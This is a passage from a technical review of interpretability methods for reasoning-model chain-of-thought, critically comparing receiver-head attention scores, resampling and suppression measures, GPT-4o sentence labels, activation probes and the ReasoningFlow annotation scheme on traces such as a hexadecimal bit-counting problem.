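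Removing the receiver heads roughly doubled the importance of planning sentences and lowered that of computation sentences. Removing random heads lowered importance almost everywhere, and the post suggests from this contrast that receiver heads "could be special". The increase for planning sentences is surprising, though, because if receiver heads carry the influence of plans to later sentences, removing them should make plans matter less. The planning sentences whose importance grew most also read like expressions of doubt, with phrases such as "wait" and "let me check", and the post raises the possibility that the language model mislabeled them.

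The post gives conflicting results for the control condition, in which random heads were removed. According to one passage, importance fell for every category except final-answer sentences, where it rose sharply. According to another, it fell to zero for every category except planning, where it rose. If the second version is right, planning became more important in both conditions, and the main contrast between receiver heads and random heads largely disappears.

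The post also describes long runs of neighboring sentences whose importance is close to zero. Removing heads makes these runs longer, but this finding does not distinguish removing receiver heads from removing random ones. One run, between about sentences 25 and 50, appears in both cases. Planning sentences never appear in these runs after removing receiver heads, which the post takes as a sign that plans behave differently.

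The sample is too small for these results to be strong evidence. The post used 12 rollouts, while the original study used 100 for each sentence. Even if the post used 12 for every sentence, a similarity threshold that split them evenly would leave about six on each side of the comparison. With groups that small and two possible answers, a sentence with no effect would get an average importance of about 0.17, roughly what a real rise in accuracy from 50% to 77% would produce. The differences between categories could easily come from this noise, and results from a single problem can't show whether they do.

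The control is also weak. It is one list of 20 heads, and the post doesn't describe matching them to the receiver heads by layer. Twenty heads make up about 1% of R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and 2% of R1-Distill-Llama-8B. The larger experiment found no significant loss of accuracy after removing 128 heads, so it would be odd if removing 20 random ones eliminated the importance of nearly every sentence. The post raises the question of whether the number of removed heads affects its results, and reports that removing receiver heads from Qwen3-14B, a newer model, had no significant effect.

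Importance scores can also change because the model has become better or worse overall. KL divergence depends on the accuracies themselves as well as the difference between them. A sentence that raises accuracy from 50% to 60% has an importance of about 0.02, but one that raises it from 89% to 99% has an importance of about 0.17. If removing heads changes the model's overall accuracy, the scores of all its sentences will shift, even if each sentence helps by as many points as before. Reporting the accuracy for each condition next to the importance would show whether overall accuracy had changed.

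A more direct experiment would leave the heads in place, block only their attention to the highest-scoring sentences, and resample from there. The control would block the same heads' attention to low-scoring sentences of similar length and position. If receiver heads carry the influence of pivotal sentences, blocking attention to the high-scoring sentences should change the later text and the answers much more than the control does. Each intervention would need a full set of rollouts, but the experiment could start with the ten or so highest-scoring sentences in a trace.

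## How well attention scores agree with resampling scores

Bogdan and colleagues used Spearman's correlation to compare their measures, averaging it over the 20 traces. The figures come from version 2 of the text, dated 25 June 2025.

| Measures compared | Mean correlation | 95% interval | Traces with a positive correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receiver-head score and mean effect on later sentences, by resampling | .22 | .17 to .30 | 18 of 20 |
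| Receiver-head score and mean effect on later sentences, by suppression | .19 | .10 to .28 | Not given |
| Suppression and resampling, over all pairs of sentences | .20 | .12 to .27 | 19 of 20 |
| Suppression and resampling, over pairs fewer than five sentences apart | .34 | .27 to .40 | Not given |

The top two rows compare one number per sentence, while the other two compare one number per pair of sentences, so .20 and .22 measure different kinds of agreement.

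### Effects on later text, not on the answer

For the top row, Bogdan and colleagues took each sentence's receiver-head score over 64 heads and compared it with the average size of the sentence's effects on later ones:

E[i] = the mean of |importance(i → j)| over all sentences j with j ≥ i + 5.

The absolute value keeps opposite effects from canceling. In the trace about page numbers, sentence 39 makes the recheck in sentence 83 less likely by 0.22 and sentence 63 makes it more likely by 0.23, so both count as influential.

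Leaving out the nearest sentences also discards some of the largest effects. Sentence 83 raises the probability of sentence 86 by 0.43, the largest effect Bogdan and colleagues describe in that trace, but this effect doesn't count toward E because the sentences are only three apart.

E measures influence on the text, not on the answer. The June text reports no correlation between receiver-head scores and counterfactual importance, so it doesn't show that attention finds the sentences that determine whether the model answers correctly.

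*Understanding reasoning with thought anchors and probes* has the closest test of how well the two scores agree. It applies the methods to synthetic criminal cases where the model returns a verdict. The average attention a sentence receives and how much resampling it changes the verdict have a Pearson correlation of .23. Most thought anchors got below-average attention, because recent sentences drew the most attention whether or not they mattered. The sentence giving the verdict didn't attend especially to thought anchors either, apart from a few cases described in the post as cherry-picked.

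This is weak evidence either way. The post describes ordinary average attention, not attention through receiver heads, so choosing different heads might give a better result. The figure also appears to come from Qwen 1.5B, for which the project ran five cases with ten rollouts. With so few rollouts, much of the variation in importance would be noise.

The post also says that the original study found a "high correlation" between resampling and masking, and that its own measures overlapped little by comparison. But the original correlations were only .20 and .34, so the two projects disagree less than the post suggests. The post's comparison did not include formal correlations between the measures, and it used an 8B model for masking and a 70B model for resampling.

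### What .22 means for one sentence

The .22 correlation is consistent in sign, with 18 of the 20 traces showing a positive correlation. If attention and influence were unrelated and the traces independent, 18 or more would be positive about once in 5,000 tries. The traces come in pairs from ten problems, so the real odds are somewhat less extreme, but chance is still a poor explanation.

The correlation of .22 is weak. Its square is about .05, so the ranking by attention accounts for about 5% of the variance in the ranking by influence. If the two scores follow a bell-shaped joint distribution and a trace has 144 sentences, two or three of the 14 sentences with the most attention would be among the 14 with the most influence, compared with one or two if the sentences were chosen at random. A tall attention spike over a sentence is therefore only slight evidence that the sentence shaped the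 text after it.

Agreement could be better at the top of the list than this suggests, because Spearman's correlation covers the whole ranking, including the dozens of routine sentences in the middle whose order doesn't matter. The number of sentences that appear in both methods' top tens would be more useful, but the June text doesn't include it.

### How much sampling noise could hide

Bogdan and colleagues call the correlations between suppression and resampling substantial, partly because the resampling scores contain random noise. Noise does lower correlations. If the true correlation is r and a share q of the variance in the resampling scores is real, the observed correlation is about

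r × √q.

The attention scores have no sampling noise, since the same model reading the same trace always gives the same weights.

| Share of the variance that is real (q) | True correlation implied by .22 |
|---|---|
| .80 | .25 |
| .50 | .31 |
| .25 | .44 |
| .10 | .70 |

If half the variance in E is noise, the true correlation is still only about .31. Attention would be a good stand-in for resampling only if nine tenths of that variance were noise. The published figures can't rule that out, but anyone with the published rollouts could check by splitting each set of 100 in half, calculating E from each half, and correlating the results.

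Because E uses an absolute value, random error raises it, and may raise it more for some sentences than others. Suppose a sentence has no effect on later ones, each of which appears in 20% of rollouts. Random error alone gives it an E of about 0.055 with 50 usable replacements and about 0.11 with ten. If the program discards paraphrases, as the formula in the June text requires, sentences with few usable replacements will look more influential than they are. Those sentences are often calculations, which get little attention from receiver heads, so this error would lower the correlation.

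Still, noise in the rollouts is probably not the main reason the correlation is low. Receiver-head scores also correlate weakly (.19) with suppression, which involves no sampling and blocks the attention that those scores measure. More rollouts alone are therefore unlikely to bring attention and resampling scores into close agreement.

### Whether position could produce the correlation

The receiver-head score and E are both averages over later sentences. Attention and influence both tend to fade with distance, so both scores could be higher for late sentences, regardless of their content, because only nearby sentences follow them.

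If position were the only link between two scores, their correlation would be roughly the product of their correlations with position. To reach .22 that way, both scores would need to correlate with position at about .47, a strong trend. Weaker trends could explain part of it. If both correlated with position at .30, removing the effect of position would lower .22 to

(.22 − .30 × .30) / (1 − .30²) = .14.

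If the trends ran in opposite directions, the same correction would raise the correlation from .22 to .34. Attention can rise or fall with position, depending on whether dilution or proximity has the stronger effect, so it is hard to guess whether .22 is too high or too low. Bogdan and colleagues don't report a correlation with the effect of position removed.

Distance is an even more obvious concern for the correlation between suppression and resampling, which is computed over pairs of sentences. If sentences mostly affect the ones right after them, both matrices will have large values near the diagonal and small ones elsewhere, and they will correlate even if they differ on every individual link. The result for nearby pairs is somewhat reassuring. Comparing only pairs less than five sentences apart removes most of the variation in distance, yet the correlation rises to .34. Distance could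 still contribute, since it varies from one to four within that group, but a correlation produced entirely by the contrast between near and far pairs should have fallen.

But the rise applies to a small part of the matrix. A trace of 144 sentences has 10,296 pairs, and only 566 (5.5%) are less than five sentences apart. Agreement is weaker for the long-range links that make a trace interesting to map, such as the one from sentence 12 to sentence 66 of the hexadecimal trace.

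### Why accurate measures would still disagree

Even with perfect measurements, attention and resampling scores wouldn't match, because they measure different things. Resampling measures a sentence's total effect on a later sentence, including effects that pass through the sentences between them, while attention reflects direct effects. Suppose a plan makes a calculation appear in 90% of rollouts instead of 20%, and the calculation makes a conclusion appear in 90% of rollouts instead of 10%. With the plan, the conclusion appears in 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of rollouts. Without it, the conclusion appears in 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 26%. Resampling therefore gives the plan an effect of 0.56 on the conclusion. In the finished trace, however, the calculation is already present. If the conclusion depends only on the calculation, blocking attention to the plan doesn't change the conclusion, and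 no head needs to attend to the plan when the model writes the conclusion.

Bogdan and colleagues expect suppression and resampling to correlate more strongly for nearby sentences, because having only a few sentences in between leaves less room for an indirect effect. The direct and total effects should therefore be closer together.

The hexadecimal trace has sentences that illustrate the main kinds of disagreement.

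| Sentence | Attention from receiver heads | Suppression | Resampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, which resolves to check the 20-bit answer | Not one of the six named peaks | Affects 43 and 66 | Accuracy still falling |
| 13, which proposes decimal conversion | Not one of the six named peaks | In none of the five named links | Highest counterfactual importance |
| 34, which gives the formula for the number of bits | One of the six named peaks | In none of the five named links | Not singled out |

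Sentence 13 matters because of the text it causes the model to write. Once written, that text serves the same purpose, so the model has little need to attend to the proposal again.

Sentence 34 is probably the reverse case, where high attention goes to a sentence that the model uses but would have written anyway. The model needs the formula in sentence 34 to turn 419,430 into a number of bits, and uses it again at sentence 63, so it makes sense that later sentences attend to it. But a model that has just converted the number to decimal to count its bits will almost certainly recall the formula or something equivalent. Resampling sentence 34 therefore produces much the same sentence, and the answer stays at 19.

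Sentence 12 is an intermediate case. It expresses the doubt that leads to the recheck, but its resampling score is low because many continuations after it still end at 20. Suppression links it to two later sentences, though the link to sentence 66 may only reflect copied words.

Attention scores also have no sign, so a high score can mean either that the model is relying on a sentence or that it is trying to refute it. For example, sentence 64 repeats the argument for 20 bits, and the model attends to it while working out why that argument is wrong.

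### Predicting importance from activations

Two papers listed for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, use probes to predict which sentences matter, but they mean different things by importance.

*Does the Model Know Which Steps Matter?* trains its probes on resampling scores, so they are a more direct substitute for resampling than attention scores are. Its abstract calls the probes' accuracy reliable but gives no figure and mentions no comparison with attention scores. It also argues that if activations predict importance, the resampling scores must reflect real properties of the model's computation rather than artifacts of the measurement. That doesn't quite follow, because activations probably also encode how predictable a sentence was, and a probe could use that to reproduce the inflated scores of overdetermined sentences.

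Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, count a sentence as important if the model can no longer reach the correct answer without that sentence. They studied five reasoning models, including R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, on two sets of mathematics problems, and kept only problems that the model usually got wrong without reasoning.

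1. They delete sentences that give away the answer on their own, and cut the trace at the earliest point where it is enough to produce the correct answer.
2. They use gradients to estimate how much each sentence influences each later one.
3. They drop the sentences with no notable influence, direct or indirect, on the last step, and label them removable.
4. They try deleting the remaining sentences one at a time, starting with the least influential. A deletion stands if at least four of five forced answers are still correct and the shortened trace is still text the model finds fairly probable. The survivors are the important sentences.

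Deleting sentences by the gradient method left 18 to 31% of the shortened trace on average. Deleting them in random order left 22 to 33%, and following a ranking by Gemini 2.5 Pro, a strong outside model that saw only the text, left 31 to 43%. Nikankin and colleagues describe the gradient method as consistently the best, but with OLMo-3-7B-Think on one of the two datasets, random order left less (24.1%) than the gradient method (26.3%). For the 14B model, the gradient method beat random order by only two to four percentage points. Gradients therefore seem to provide some information about which sentences can be deleted, but not much.

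They then trained a probe to separate important sentences from removable ones. It averages the activations over the tokens of a sentence, joins the averages from all layers, and feeds them to a small neural network. Half the test sentences were important, so guessing would score 50%. The probes reached at least 80% accuracy across models and datasets, while Gemini reached at most 60% even with the full trace. When the model processed a sentence without the text before it, accuracy fell by 10 to 20 points. A regression on surface features such as position and length did better than chance but far worse than the probe.

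The probe that reached 80% was neither trained nor tested on the sentences deleted in step 4, which are probably the hardest to classify. The labels come from the model's own gradients, so a probe on its activations might learn how the labels were made as well as which sentences are important, although Nikankin and colleagues ran a control with other labels. They describe random splits of the data. If sentences from one trace can appear in both the training and test sets, the probe might learn features of particular problems. For the 14B model, a probe on all layers has about 30 million weights, enough to learn many such features.

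Probes also worked when one model read another model's traces, so the signal they use probably comes partly from the text. The same is probably true of the signal behind the teacher-student agreement in *Hiding in Plain Sight*.

Nikankin and colleagues compare the probe with text embeddings, a language model's judgment and surface features, but their main text includes no attention baseline. As a rough comparison, an attention score that correlates at .22 with some measure will place a sentence on the correct side of that measure's median about 57% of the time. The probe's 80% is much higher, but that figure is for a different target and excludes the hardest cases.

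The difference in target matters most for sentence 13 of the hexadecimal trace, which has the highest counterfactual importance of any sentence there. If someone deletes it but keeps the decimal conversion, the model can still read that 419,430 lies between 2¹⁸ and 2¹⁹ and will almost certainly answer 19, so sentence 13 is removable. Removal identifies the sentences a finished argument needs, much as forced answering does, but it misses the sentence that led the model to that argument. A probe trained on removal labels would probably miss it too.

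Probes have a practical advantage over receiver heads. A probe can score a sentence as soon as the model writes it, because the sentence's activations depend only on the text up to that point. A receiver-head score can't be computed until the model has written several more sentences, and it changes as the trace goes on.

*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues) introduces AttriCoT, another method that takes less compute than resampling. It divides a trace into units and estimates a causal model of how each unit affects the probability of later ones. The number of forward passes is proportional to the number of units, so AttriCoT takes roughly as much compute as suppression, but it doesn't need access to the model's attention. Like suppression, it measures how likely the text of an existing trace is, so it would not show what the model would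 have written instead.

### Screening and confirmation

Using attention scores to choose which sentences to resample would save compute, but with a correlation of .22, it would miss many of the most influential ones. Under the same bell-shaped assumption as before, resampling only the fifth of sentences with the most attention would reduce compute by 80% but find only about a third of the most influential tenth, compared with a fifth of them for a random selection of the same size. In the hexadecimal trace, resampling only the six named peaks would miss sentence 13.

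For finding every sentence that changes the answer, a first pass with ten rollouts per sentence is probably a better screen than attention, because it gives a rough measure of each sentence's effect on the answer. Attention is more useful when even ten rollouts per sentence would take too much compute, as with thousands of traces. It is also more useful when a researcher compares mean scores between groups of hundreds of sentences, since an error in one sentence's score then matters much less. Attention is also a reasonable guide to where a long trace changes task.

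Suppression works best for finding which earlier sentence a later sentence draws on, especially over short distances, where it agrees best with resampling. A strong link between distant sentences is a reason to run rollouts from the earlier one and check whether the later one still appears.

Only resampling can confirm that a sentence changed the answer. With 100 rollouts on each side, it takes about 420,000 tokens per sentence in an average trace, which is practical for a handful of candidates. Probes might eventually identify better candidates than attention does, but nobody appears to have tested a probe, receiver-head scores and a ten-rollout pass on the same traces. The published rollouts would be enough to evaluate all three methods.

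## Whether the sentences found match labels assigned from text

Attention and resampling scores are calculated without considering what kind of step a sentence is, which people can judge by reading it. If the high-scoring sentences were always plans and expressions of doubt, a search for "Let me" and "Wait" would find them without rollouts. In the Alignment Forum post, Bogdan and colleagues write that all three of their methods point to sentences that organize the reasoning, mostly plans and expressions of doubt. That claim depends on behavior labels that a language model assigned to each sentence from its text.

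### The eight labels

Bogdan and colleagues adapted their labels from an earlier study of reasoning models. The shares below come from the June 2025 text and cover the main model's 20 traces.

| Label | What it covers | Share of sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | Algebra, arithmetic and other steps toward the answer | 32.7% |
| Fact retrieval | Recalling facts, formulas or details of the problem | 20.1% |
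| Planning | Stating or deciding what to do next | 15.5% |
| Uncertainty management | Confusion, re-evaluation and backtracking | 14.0% |
| Result consolidation | Combining or summarizing intermediate results | At most 14.6%, together with self-checking |
| Self-checking | Verifying earlier steps | See above |
| Problem setup | Reading or rephrasing the question | 2.4% |
| Final answer | Stating the answer | 0.7% |

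GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, labeled the sentences in April and May 2025. For each trace, it received the problem and the complete list of sentences. For each sentence, it returned one or more labels and a prediction of which earlier sentences that sentence depended on. A ninth label, "unknown", covered sentences that didn't fit the other eight.

Allowing several labels makes sense, since many sentences do two things at once. In sentence 34 of the hexadecimal trace, the model recalls the formula for the number of bits and says it will use that formula. But the printed transcript gives only one label per sentence, so the list was cut down to one at some point. Sentence 34 is labeled fact retrieval. A different rule for choosing among the labels could have made it planning, which would have changed the averages for both groups.

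GPT-4o was also given the whole trace, including the text after the sentence it was labeling. It may have been more likely to label a suggestion as a plan if the model went on to follow it. In that case, planning sentences would have more influence on later text partly because of how GPT-4o assigned the labels.

Backtracking, in which a model abandons one approach for another, has no label of its own. It falls under uncertainty management, so any claim about backtracking based on these labels is about a much wider group of sentences. In the hexadecimal trace, that group has 13 of the 74 printed sentences, including "Hmm, let's see." and the remark that the model has no calculator. The model doesn't abandon an approach in either of these. The clearest change of approach in the trace is sentence 13, where the model turns to decimal conversion, but GPT-4o labeled it planning.

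The prompt's wording allows sentence 13 to be labeled either planning or uncertainty management. It defines planning as "stating or deciding on a plan of action", but its definition of uncertainty management includes "proposing alternative plans", and sentence 13 begins with "Alternatively". Sentence 13 has the highest counterfactual importance in the trace, and it could count toward either group's average.

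### What each measure favors

The measures agree on planning and uncertainty management but not on self-checking.

| Label | Attention from receiver heads | Counterfactual importance |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | High | High |
| Uncertainty management | High | High |
| Self-checking | High | Low |
| Fact retrieval | Lower | Lower |
| Computation | Lower | Lower |

Counterfactual importance is moderately high for problem setup, a rare label that appears near the start of a trace, and lowest for final answers, which are also rare. Forced-answer importance is instead higher for computation, as expected, because sentences score well on this measure only when the working so far already supports an answer.

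Self-checking sentences mostly come in the second half of a trace, when the answer is often nearly settled. Replacing one then changes little, because most rollouts reach the same answer anyway, but later sentences can still attend to it. For example, sentence 46 of the hexadecimal trace, "Wait, let me check my calculations again.", is one of the six named attention peaks, though the check it starts only confirms the value the model already had. Position in the trace also affects attention scores, so it may explain some of the disagreement between those scores and the effect of replacing a sentence.

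Planning sentences have high counterfactual importance, but their scores often reflect the difference between having a plan at that point and doing something else, rather than the difference between one plan and another. When Bogdan and colleagues labeled the replacement sentences, they found that replacements for computations and expressions of doubt usually had the same label as the original, while replacements for plans and recalled facts more often had a different one. The high scores therefore do not show that the choice of plan matters most.

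In the smaller model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, planning and uncertainty management again had higher counterfactual importance than computation and fact retrieval. With its top 64 heads, the gaps in attention between labels looked smaller than in the main model. Bogdan and colleagues therefore ran paired t-tests on the labels' scores within each trace, comparing planning, uncertainty management and self-checking each with fact retrieval and with computation. All six tests gave p ≤ .01. Finding the same pattern in two models from different families is decent evidence that it isn't specific to one model, though both trained on R1's output and worked on the same ten problems.

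The pattern may not hold outside mathematics. *Understanding reasoning with thought anchors and probes* also used GPT-4o to label sentences, in traces from Llama 70B on 18 ambiguous criminal cases. The thought anchors it found were generally fact-retrieval sentences, not planning or uncertainty management. The post suggests that mathematics needs strict planning, while a legal judgment needs the model to combine many facts.

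A simpler possibility is that fact retrieval accounts for many of the anchors because the models did a lot of it, as the post also reports. This can happen with any common label, even if its sentences are no more important than others. Suppose a trace has 60 fact-retrieval sentences, six of them anchors, and ten planning sentences, three of them anchors. Two thirds of the anchors are then fact retrieval, but a planning sentence is three times as likely to be an anchor. Bogdan and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing average importance per label, so the two results may conflict less than they seem to.

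### Averages and individual sentences

A label can have a high average score and still be a poor guide to which sentences score highly. The t-tests on the Llama model illustrate this. If a trace has 144 sentences and the main model's shares, it contains about 22 planning sentences and 47 computations. If scores also follow a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, and traces differ only by chance variation among their sentences, then with 20 traces an average gap of only about a sixth of a standard deviation is enough for p = .01. At that gap, a randomly chosen planning sentence outscores a randomly chosen computation about 55% of the time. The real gap is probably larger, since traces differ in other ways too, but its size can't be worked out from the p-values alone.

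Categories of sentences can have quite different average scores and still overlap a lot. Suppose planning and uncertainty management sentences are 30% of a trace and score half a standard deviation above the rest on average. They would then make up about half of the top-scoring tenth of sentences, but a reader who flagged all of them as top-scoring would be right only about one time in six.

In the hexadecimal trace, the labels that receiver heads favor (planning, uncertainty management and self-checking) cover 22 of the 74 printed sentences, including four of the six named peaks (20, 42, 46 and 64). The other two peaks are sentence 34, labeled fact retrieval, and sentence 59, labeled result consolidation. Six sentences chosen at random would include about two with the favored labels on average, and four or more about 6% of the time. Selecting sentences by these labels would therefore find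 most of the named peaks, but also 18 other sentences. These figures are at most a rough guide to the overlap, because Bogdan and colleagues give the six peaks only as examples.

Two measures can also pick out different sentences with the same label. Sentences 13 and 20 are both labeled planning, but counterfactual importance picks out 13 and attention picks out 20. Averaging by label hides this difference, because each measure still ranks a planning sentence as important.

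The published evidence therefore supports a difference between group averages, but not a sentence-by-sentence match. The June 2025 abstract makes the stronger claim that specialized heads "consistently attend from subsequent sentences to thought anchors". One could test this by correlating receiver-head scores with counterfactual importance separately within each label. If the correlation disappeared among planning sentences, the heads would be responding to the type of sentence, and a reader could find the same sentences nearly as well from the text.

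Other work suggests that text alone is a poor guide to how much an individual sentence matters. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* begins with two self-checking steps from one trace on a competition geometry problem. Resampling shows that they differ in importance, although they look equally important in the text. The paper also finds that steps with a clear effect on the outcome are relatively rare, which limits how precisely any broad label can pick them out. If 5% of sentences were consequential and all of them were plans or doubts, only about one in six plans and doubts would be consequential.

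In the same paper, models trained to predict importance from the text identified consequential steps reasonably well in traces with wrong answers but poorly in traces with right ones, likely because a wrong answer often results from a visible mistake. Using a different method, Nikankin and colleagues similarly find that a model's activations contain more information than the tokens of the trace for identifying the important steps.

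### Doubtful labels in the transcript

The counts above take GPT-4o's labels as correct, and several of them are open to question.

| Sentence | GPT-4o's label | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 4, "Let me check that." | Uncertainty management | Sentence 46 has nearly the same wording and is labeled self-checking |
| 28, "Now, adding all these up:" | Result consolidation | It announces a calculation, as sentence 20 does, and 20 is labeled planning |
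| 50 to 58, the repeated conversion | Computation | They verify an earlier result, which is the definition of self-checking |
| 59, "That seems correct." | Result consolidation | It confirms a check |
| 66, "Ah, perhaps because leading zeros are not counted." | Planning | It proposes an explanation, not an action |

In sentence 66, the model has two conflicting answers and thinks of a reason for the conflict. None of the eight labels covers a hypothesis like this, or a conclusion that the model reaches in words, so GPT-4o used the nearest one, planning. It did the same with sentence 72, which explains the leading zeros again, so two of the trace's eight planning sentences don't plan anything. If this is common, the planning label partly covers steps in words that are neither recalled facts nor doubts, and its high scores may come from insights as well as plans. *Exploration of Counterfactual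 Importance and Attention Heads* raised a related suspicion after finding that its most important planning sentences read like doubts.

The self-checking label is even less stable. Only sentence 46 has that label in the transcript, although sentences 50 to 63 all repeat or confirm earlier work. In the trace about page numbers, GPT-4o gave the label to "Correct. And for the tens place...", which is hard to distinguish in kind from "That seems correct." If GPT-4o tends to label the sentence that announces a check but not the ones that carry it out, we can learn little about checks themselves from the high attention to self-checking sentences. That attention would be another sign that receiver heads favor sentences that open a task.

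These choices change how many peaks have favored labels. If sentence 34 counts as planning and sentence 59 as self-checking, all six named peaks do. But sentences 42 and 64 mainly repeat the old argument for 20 bits, so a reader could reasonably call them result consolidation, which would leave only two of the original four peaks with favored labels. Applying the more generous labeling consistently also means labeling sentences 50 to 63 as self-checking. The favored labels then cover 37 of the 74 sentences, so we would expect three of the six peaks to have them by chance.

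Random labeling errors would shrink the differences between groups, so the true differences could be larger than the reported ones. Errors that depend on a sentence's wording are more worrying. Eight of the 13 uncertainty management sentences have seven words or fewer. Attention scores tend to be higher for short sentences, so comparing labels among sentences with similar token counts would show how much of the difference remains.

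Bogdan and colleagues provide some evidence that the labels are not arbitrary. They trained a linear classifier to predict each sentence's label from the main model's last-layer activations, averaged over the sentence. No trace appeared in both the training and test data. The classifier recovered 83% of the sentences labeled problem setup, 79% of those labeled uncertainty management and 74% of those labeled computation, and its F1 score averaged .71 over the eight labels. Most of the labels therefore correspond to some regular difference between sentences. But a classifier that detected "Wait" and digits could also do well, and these scores don't establish whether GPT-4o labeled sentence 66 correctly.

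### A scheme with measured human agreement

The usual way to test a set of labels is to have several people apply it independently and measure how often they agree. Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) did this for a more detailed scheme in *ReasoningFlow*. Their comparison of existing schemes lists the one in *Thought Anchors* as verified by more than one person, but the appendix that defines its labels gives no agreement figure.

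*ReasoningFlow* turns a trace into a graph whose points are steps and whose links are relations between them. A step is usually a sentence, but a sentence that does two jobs becomes two steps. The scheme has eight labels for steps:

- planning, reasoning and reflection, which are the core types
- fact, restatement, assumption, example and conclusion, which mark special roles

Another 14 labels describe the links, such as those that connect a plan to the step that carries it out or a premise to a result.

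Four members of the team labeled 31 traces from QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from the Qwen family, on questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry. Two people worked separately on each trace. Lee and colleagues measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance).

Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, and researchers usually treat values above .8 as reliable. It was .885 for step labels, over 1,657 steps, and .919 for links, over 122,630 pairs of steps. If two randomly assigned step labels would differ 75% of the time, an alpha of .885 means the annotators disagreed on about 9% of steps.

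These values are high, but the conditions favored agreement. The annotators had helped write the paper, and one of them had already divided the traces into steps for everyone. People who knew the scheme only from its written guide would probably agree less. The figures also don't apply to GPT-4o's labels, which use a different scheme. The annotators disagreed most often over whether a step was reasoning or something else. For example, one sentence mentions the midpoint formula and proposes to use it, and one annotator called it reasoning while another called it planning. Sentence 34 of the hexadecimal trace has the same ambiguity.

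*ReasoningFlow*'s definitions resolve some of the doubtful cases. Speculation counts as reasoning, so sentence 66 would no longer be a plan. "That seems correct." would be a reflection with a positive link to the step it approves. Sentences 4, 20, 28 and 46 would all be planning, because short announcements of the next step and proposals to verify something count as plans. Backtracking is a link from an abandoned plan to its alternative. This seems better than labeling a single sentence, because whether sentence 13 abandons an approach depends on what came before it.

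The links also help explain why self-checking sentences differ so much in importance. Lee and colleagues used language models to label 1,260 traces from five models, separating checks that corrected an earlier step from those that didn't. When a check in the middle of the reasoning led to an explicit correction, 84% of the corrected steps were right, compared with 64% of the originals. The corrected steps also fed into a correct final answer more often, 20% of the time compared with 5%. A single self-checking label therefore averages together checks that lead to a correction, which can matter a lot, and checks like sentence 46, which mostly confirm earlier work.

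The mix of steps in these traces also varied more with the task than with the model. Mathematics traces had more chains of deduction, and argumentation traces had more sequences of plans. This fits the finding that anchors in legal cases tend to be different kinds of sentence from those in mathematics, and it is a reason not to apply label averages from one task to another.

### Suppression scores against links in the text

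Lee and colleagues also tested whether the links that readers see in a trace match the dependencies inside the model. They estimated those dependencies with the suppression scores from *Thought Anchors*, which measure how much blocking attention to an earlier step changes the predictions for a later one. The main test used traces from QwQ-32B on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a competition for strong high-school students.

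1. Language models divided each trace into steps and labeled the links between them.
2. Lee and colleagues computed the suppression score for pairs consisting of a step and a later step.
3. They used the scores to predict which pairs had a link, and traced how precision (the share of predicted pairs that really have a link) changed with recall (the share of all links found).
4. They compared the result with random guessing and with a rule that links each step to the one, two, three or more steps closest to it.

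The suppression scores predicted links better than random guessing, but not significantly better than choosing the closest steps. Lee and colleagues conclude that the scores predict links mainly because of distance. Nearby steps tend both to be linked and to have high suppression scores, so the scores can look informative without identifying particular connections.

Random guessing is easy to beat in these traces. QwQ-32B's AIME traces averaged about 456 steps, which gives more than 100,000 possible pairs. Lee and colleagues report between 1.3 and 2 links per step across models and tasks, and at that rate fewer than 1% of the pairs have a link. Any score that falls with the distance between steps would do better than random guessing.

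Most of the weaknesses in this comparison would make suppression look worse than it is. Gemini-3-Pro supplied the links, and its F1 against the human annotations was only .646, so even a score that tracked the true links perfectly would appear to make many mistakes.

The annotation guide also conflicts with suppression wherever a trace repeats itself. Under the guide, annotators link only to the original when several steps state the same thing. In the hexadecimal trace, they would link a later step that uses 419,430 to sentence 32, which calculates it. The suppression score for that pair may still be low, because sentence 33 repeats the number. The two methods would then disagree even if the annotation and the score were both accurate.

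Short links probably also dominate the result. According to the guide, links from a plan to its execution, and from a general fact to its details, usually span no more than two steps, so the nearest-step rule does well on them by design. The five links that Bogdan and colleagues singled out in the hexadecimal trace are much longer, at 14 to 54 sentences. A test for links of that kind would compare only pairs the same distance apart, such as all pairs 20 steps apart, and check whether linked pairs have higher scores, so that distance couldn't help. The existing result still means that a high suppression score between neighboring steps is weak evidence of a specific connection.

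The test also didn't involve receiver heads, so it doesn't show whether broadcasting sentences correspond to anything in the annotated graphs. A receiver-head score belongs to one sentence instead of a pair, and the closest equivalent in a graph is the number of later steps that link back to that sentence. Plans would probably score low on that count. When a plan leads to several parallel lines of work, the guide links it only to the first step of each, so sentence 20 might have a single link to the arithmetic that follows, even though it is one of the named attention peaks. A fairer count would include every later step reachable from a sentence through a chain of links, which would credit sentence 20 with the whole calculation it opens.

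## Other attention scores and what they are used for

A receiver-head score measures how strongly later sentences in a trace attend to an earlier one. Other scores differ in which tokens attend, which text they attend to, or which heads they include. *How Do Answer Tokens Read Reasoning Traces?* (Chen, Liu et al., 2026) measures attention from the final answer back to the trace. Many traces open by restating the question, and *Echoes as Anchors* (Hao, Li et al., 2026) measures how much the trace attends to that opening. Two other papers score text in the prompt. *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (Zhong, Lai et al., 2026) scores the sentences of short stories, and *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (Shan, Hu et al., 2026) scores records scattered through a long passage.

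| Score | Tokens that attend | Text they attend to | Heads | Pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receiver-head score | Trace sentences at least four later | A trace sentence | 16 to 64 with the highest kurtosis | Mean over tokens, sentences and heads |
| Chen and colleagues | Final answer | Trace tokens | Middle-to-late layers | Sum over answer tokens, or average position |
| Hao and colleagues | Whole trace | Restated question | All heads in each layer, averaged | Sum over the restatement, mean over attending tokens |
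| Zhong and colleagues | Trace and answer | Story sentences in the prompt | All heads in the last layer, averaged | Mean |
| Shan and colleagues | Token before each item the model lists | A record in the prompt | Each head separately | Sum over the record, mean over items |

Averaging all the heads in a layer is simpler than selecting some. But it mixes heads that track content with heads that put most of their weight on the first token, so a change in the average can come from either group.

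### From the answer back to the trace

Chen and colleagues' score starts once the trace is complete. For each token i of the answer, they rescale its attention weights on the trace so that they sum to 1, and calculate the average position it attends to:

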